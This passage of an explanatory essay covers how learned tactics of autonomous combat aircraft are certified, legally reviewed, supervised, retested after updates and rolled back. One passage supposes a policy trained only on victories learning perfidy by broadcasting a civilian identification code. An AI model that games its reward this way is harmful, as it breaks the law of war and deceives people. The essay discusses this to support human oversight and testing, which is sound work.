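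An assurance case also takes a lot of work to write and keep up to date. A bigger problem is that the people who write it usually want the system approved, and may list only the doubts they can answer. Someone outside the programme should write that list, perhaps starting with the pilots who beat the pass in testing.

### Certifying one task at a time

Section 5.6.2 of the Department of Defense's guidebook describes another approach, task-based certification, which resembles the way a pilot qualifies. A new pilot might first qualify to fly in formation, then to fight one opponent, and later to lead others. Testers would certify an autonomous aircraft for a few tasks, let it into limited service, and certify it for more as it improves. They would divide complex tasks into smaller ones with measurable standards, and withhold certification for any task they don't yet trust it to perform.

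Commanders would find such a certificate easier to use than a long argument. A squadron planning a mission needs to know whether the aircraft may fight near friendly aircraft, and can check that quickly in a list of certified tasks. But a certificate doesn't show why testers trust the system, which matters when something changes. The two approaches work well together when an assurance case supports each certified task.

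Task-based certification can miss emergent tactics because a task can leave the method open. Suppose testers certify the aircraft to "fight one opponent at close range" when it flies only the baseline. If a later version starts flying the offset pass, it is still doing the certified task, so the certificate would appear to cover a tactic that nobody has examined. The certificate should therefore name the approved tactics, or at least the range of distances, speeds and angles that the tests covered.

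A retrained policy may do well at a new task but worse than before at an old one, so testers may need to repeat the earlier certifications as well. This is another limit of the comparison with human pilots, since an instructor who has watched a pilot hold formation for a year can reasonably expect the pilot to do it next week.

### When a new tactic needs a lawyer

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" for legality. Britain is a member, and although the United States is not, its own policy requires legal review of weapons. For autonomous weapons, US Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding.

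Lawyers normally judge a weapon by how they expect it to be used. They ask whether users can direct it at military targets, whether its effects on civilians would be excessive, and whether any treaty bans it. A learned tactic can change those answers even if the weapon stays the same. The treaty that requires these reviews also covers methods of warfare, which could reasonably include a new tactic.

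The offset pass probably wouldn't need another full review, because it uses the same gun against the same kind of target and a human still approves the engagement. But if the aircraft learned to fly it low over towns, missed shots and wreckage would land there, and the lawyers should review it again.

Other tactics could be illegal. An aircraft might learn in simulation that opponents hold their fire when it transmits a civilian identification code. This would raise its success rate, so training would reinforce the trick. Killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian is a war crime called perfidy, but a reward that counts only victories would not discourage it.

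A test team could refer a new tactic to a lawyer if it changes what the weapon is likely to hit, increases the danger to civilians, relies on deception, or reduces the human role in decisions to fire. For software updates, the lawyer could start with the description of the tactic and the conditions in the assurance case, and repeat only the parts of the earlier review that the update affects.

### A manual for supervising agents

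Even after a tactic is approved, the pilot supervising the aircraft has to decide whether to stop it when it does something odd. Search, the test pilot who had to override an uncrewed aircraft on its first autonomous flight, argues that Air Force manuals don't prepare people for this. Crews learn from them to treat a surprise as a malfunction, and an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed set of actions approved in advance.

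Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying rules for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Search reviewed them and says there is still no guidance on telling a clever agent from a broken one. The manual he proposes would apply to any aircraft, as the Air Force's existing manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation do. The planned uncrewed aircraft share a common software core, so a lesson learned on one could apply to several. He doesn't want to put the manual's rules in Directive 3000.09, because they would be too detailed for it.

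His manual would rate risk by how hard a task is for the agent. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle to learn the B-2 bomber's mission, but an agent has no concept of either mission, only inputs and outputs. The manual would therefore classify smaller tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release. Before a flight, the crew would compare the inputs the agent is likely to receive that day with those it received in training.

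Search also wants to replace intuition with probabilities measured in simulation, shown as a heat map of how reliably the agent performs each task in different conditions. Using the invented figures from earlier, the map might show that the offset pass succeeds 70% of the time with fresh sensor data and 66% with realistic delay and error. He warns that training conditions may not match combat, and that even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make mistakes if its latest update contained a bug. The heat map can therefore be only as accurate as the simulator, and each update needs a new map.

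The operator's attention is the third input to his risk rating. Someone landing an aircraft with a joystick can control only one aircraft at a time, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas might control hundreds. A task should count as harder when it needs more commands than the operator can give. If a fighter pilot can check an uncrewed aircraft once every five minutes and each engagement lasts two minutes, about 40% of engagements will include a check. An aircraft that needs approval partway through the offset pass would usually not get it.

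### Predictable to whom?

The case for restricting systems to predictable behaviour is strong. A friendly pilot flying near an AI-controlled aircraft has to know where it will go, and a commander who can't anticipate what a weapon will do can hardly take responsibility for using it. Predictable behaviour is also quicker to test and review. The main drawback is that the restriction rules out tactics better than the ones people already have. An enemy may also learn to predict the aircraft.

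Search replies that the Air Force pays for agents because they improvise, and that it should buy more remote-controlled drones and missiles if it isn't willing to let them. This leaves out a middle option, in which developers let a system improvise in simulation, then freeze the policy and teach crews the tactics that pass testing. The supervising pilot could then know to expect the offset pass, which would still surprise an enemy. Search's argument is stronger for situations that nobody has prepared for, such as a patrol area that suddenly loses a corner, because no approved response exists.

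His evidence is also limited. He describes the turn he overrode as inappropriate, so it isn't an example of a pilot overriding a surprising but correct maneuver. His prediction that operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand is plausible, but it comes from his experience, not from a measured comparison.

An example from Go supports part of this argument. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The commentators might well have overruled the move if they had been able to. The comparison is limited, though, because they had time to study the board afterwards and weren't responsible for anyone's safety.

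How often a pilot should step in depends on how many surprises are faults and how much harm each error does. As an example with invented figures, suppose that in 1,000 combat engagements the aircraft flies the offset pass 120 times and makes a dangerous fault 10 times. Both look strange to an untrained pilot. If the pilot stops a pass, the aircraft flies the baseline instead, and its chance of being shot down rises from 20% to 30%. Half of the faults would destroy the aircraft if nobody stopped them.

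| Pilot's response | Passes stopped | Faults stopped | Aircraft lost, compared with never stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stops every surprise** | 120 | 10 | 7 more |
| **Recognises nine passes out of ten and stops everything else** | 12 | 10 | About 4 fewer |

A pilot who stops everything saves five aircraft from faults but loses twelve more to the enemy. A trained pilot does better than one who stops everything or one who stops nothing. In a test flight with simulated weapons, a good pass that is stopped only has to be repeated. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that pilots react in time. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots they often couldn't, so the automatic safety system would have to catch many of the faults.

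Training should therefore teach crews to recognise the pass, predict what comes next and know which signs mean a fault. Instructors could mix recordings of good passes with recordings that contain planted faults and ask pilots which passes they would stop. They should count needless stops as well as missed faults, because otherwise a pilot who stopped every pass would get full marks.

### Units that develop tactics for uncrewed aircraft

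The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis is starting to give Collaborative Combat Aircraft to operators. Such a unit can find problems that a test pilot might miss, because its members have to plan missions, maintain the aircraft and fly alongside them. A learned tactic has no group of people who know it well enough to present it to a review board, and the unit could provide one.

Pilots have begun to practise with more than one uncrewed aircraft at a time. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges describes an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58As. The Air Force says the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their situational awareness, but Hodges gives no measurements. He calls the aircraft semi-autonomous and doesn't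 describe a new tactic. TheFULL account also doesn't show how well pilots would control the aircraft in combat.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Swarm Forge, a competitive project that brings combat units and technology companies together to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI. Competition is a good way to produce ideas quickly, but contestants adapt to the rules, as Falco did when it flew close head-on attacks in a contest that didn't enforce training rules. A winning swarm tactic should still go through an independent comparison with current practice before anyone approves it.

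The Department of Defense's guidebook makes a similar distinction. It describes experimentation as a way to explore unknowns rather than certify, with flexible goals and measures that may change during the experiment. An experimental unit can change a tactic every day while it is learning. Once it thinks a tactic is ready, it should freeze the software and hand it to testers who set their pass criteria in advance.

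### What should trigger a retest

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), leaves the criteria for retesting a system in service to the program manager. The manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but the conditions in the assurance case suggest criteria for a learned tactic. Testers should retest the tactic when any condition that the approval relied on changes.

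| Trigger | Example | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **New software** | Developers retrain the policy. | How often the aircraft flies the pass, how it flies it, and whether it still beats the baseline |
| **New sensors or aircraft** | A new camera reports the opponent's position later, or the policy moves to another airframe. | The tests with sensor delay and error, and the tests on hardware |
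| **New mission** | The aircraft has to protect a transport instead of fighting alone. | The commander's goal and limits, then the comparison with the baseline |
| **New opponent** | Enemy pilots start turning into the pass early. | The tests against adaptive opponents |
| **Learning in the field** | The aircraft adjusts its own policy after each mission. | Every test behind the approval |

A new mission is the easiest of these to overlook, because the aircraft hasn't changed. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles with it, they worked out new techniques. An autonomous aircraft has no crew on board to do that, so testers have to find out whether it can handle the new task.

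Moving a policy to another airframe can also change its behaviour. Developers may have to compress or convert it to run on a different computer, and Department of Defense testers are expected to consider the effects. For the offset pass, even a small extra delay could matter in the seconds before the aircraft cross.

### When 24 passes become 62

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the approved version flies the offset pass in 24 of 200 varied engagements (12%). Developers then update the software to improve fuel use. In another 200 engagements from the same reserved scenarios, the new version flies the pass in 62 (31%).

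The testers first check whether chance could explain the increase. A standard formula divides the difference between the two rates by the variation expected if nothing had changed:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ is 0.12, p₂ is 0.31 and p̄ is their average, 0.215. Each version flew 200 runs, so n₁ and n₂ are both 200:

z = 0.19 / √(0.215 × 0.785 × 0.01) ≈ 4.6

If the update had changed nothing, a difference this large would appear by chance about four times in a million. The usual 5% threshold, a z of 1.96, would flag any count above 38 or below 13. It would also flag about one in 20 harmless updates, so a team that frequently updates its software needs a stricter threshold.

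The change would again be hard to see in the win rate, because the expected overall rate rises only from 61.2% to 63.1%, an increase a developer might even welcome. But against prepared opponents, who beat the pass more often than they beat the baseline, the expected rate would fall from 53.2% to about 50.4%.

To find the cause, the testers first check that the second set of runs didn't happen to include more head-on starts. They then vary the opponent's starting angle and find that the aircraft now flies the pass when the opponent's nose points within about 50 degrees of it. The approval covers only angles up to 20 degrees, so about 38 of the 62 passes fall outside it.

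The pass may also work at wider angles, so the update isn't necessarily worse. Until testers have compared the pass with the baseline at those angles, the squadron should keep the old version, or use the new one with the switch set to run the baseline software beyond 20 degrees. If the pass does well, the commander can extend the approval to those angles.

### Regression tests and isolated code

The 200 runs are a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find out whether an update broke something. Ordinary software should usually give the same output for the same input, but a retrained policy will rarely issue exactly the same commands, so testers have to compare rates and measurements. Counting how often the policy flies the pass isn't enough, because a new version could still fly it 24 times but cross at 520 feet instead of 600, leaving almost no margin before the 500-foot limit.

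Testers can automate most of these runs, as the Department of Defense's manual recommends, and should keep a record of every version of the data and the model. The manual notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models. A team that retrains the policy with unchanged settings therefore still has to run the tests.

Code isolation can reduce retesting. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical software, such as flight controls, separate from the rest, so that a change to less important software needs only limited tests. For example, changing the colours on the supervising pilot's map shouldn't require hundreds of air combat runs.

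Nobody can isolate the offset pass inside the policy, because the same parameters also produce the baseline tactic and everything else the aircraft does. An update to the software that combines sensor readings can also affect the tactic, even if an engineer labels the update noncritical, because it changes the policy's inputs.

### Drift and forgetting in service

A tactic can become less effective even if nobody changes the software, because the data a system receives in service may gradually stop resembling its training data. This is called data drift, and it can happen when an enemy buys faster aircraft or sensors wear out. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support timely detection of data drift. They can do this by comparing recent speeds, angles and sensor errors with those in the approved tests.

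The squadron can also track results directly. Suppose it reviews the offset pass after every 20 uses and suspends it if nine or fewer succeeded. If the success rate is still 70%, about 2% of reviews will lead to a suspension by chance. If opponents have learned to counter the pass and the rate has dropped to 40%, about 76% of reviews will lead to a suspension. Waiting for 50 uses would make the test more reliable, but the squadron would lose more aircraft before detecting the drop.

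A system that keeps learning in service can change after it is tested, so test results describe it only as it was at the time of the test. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. That may be sensible in one forest but would make the vehicle useless on a dirt road. Operators might not notice the change at first.

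Learning can also erase old skills. The guidebook calls this "catastrophic forgetting": new experience eventually replaces nearly all of a system's original training. Suppose the aircraft spends six months on quiet patrols. Its policy may get better at patrolling but lose the ability to avoid an opponent that turns into the pass. If that situation makes up 1% of the regression runs, 200 runs will contain only about two examples, and failing every one would lower the overall success rate by at most one percentage point. Testers need a separate set of rare but dangerous situations, with enough runs of each to notice a failure.

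If 20 aircraft each learn from their own missions, the squadron soon has 20 different policies. Comparing each policy with the baseline would take at least 356 runs, or 7,120 in total, and the results would be out of date after the next mission. A safer arrangement is for the aircraft to record their experience without changing their policies. Developers can then retrain one policy on all the recordings, test it and release it to the whole squadron.

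### Going back to an earlier version

When a retest finds a problem, rolling back to an earlier version of the software is often the quickest remedy, provided the squadron has kept that version and knows it still works. An old policy may not be able to process data from a new sensor, or may lack a fix that developers made after an opponent found a weakness. Testers should therefore check the rollback version as well as the new one each time the aircraft changes.

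After a rollback, crews who have trained with the new version may still expect the aircraft to pass to one side when the old version would approach from behind. The supervising pilot's display should show which version each aircraft is running, and crews should practise switching back to the old version before they need to.

If the squadron wants to withdraw only the offset pass, going back to a version without it may also remove unrelated improvements, because the pass isn't a separate piece of software. A simpler option is to have the switch that enforces the approval run the baseline software in every engagement, and to keep the newer policy for patrols and other tasks it still performs well.
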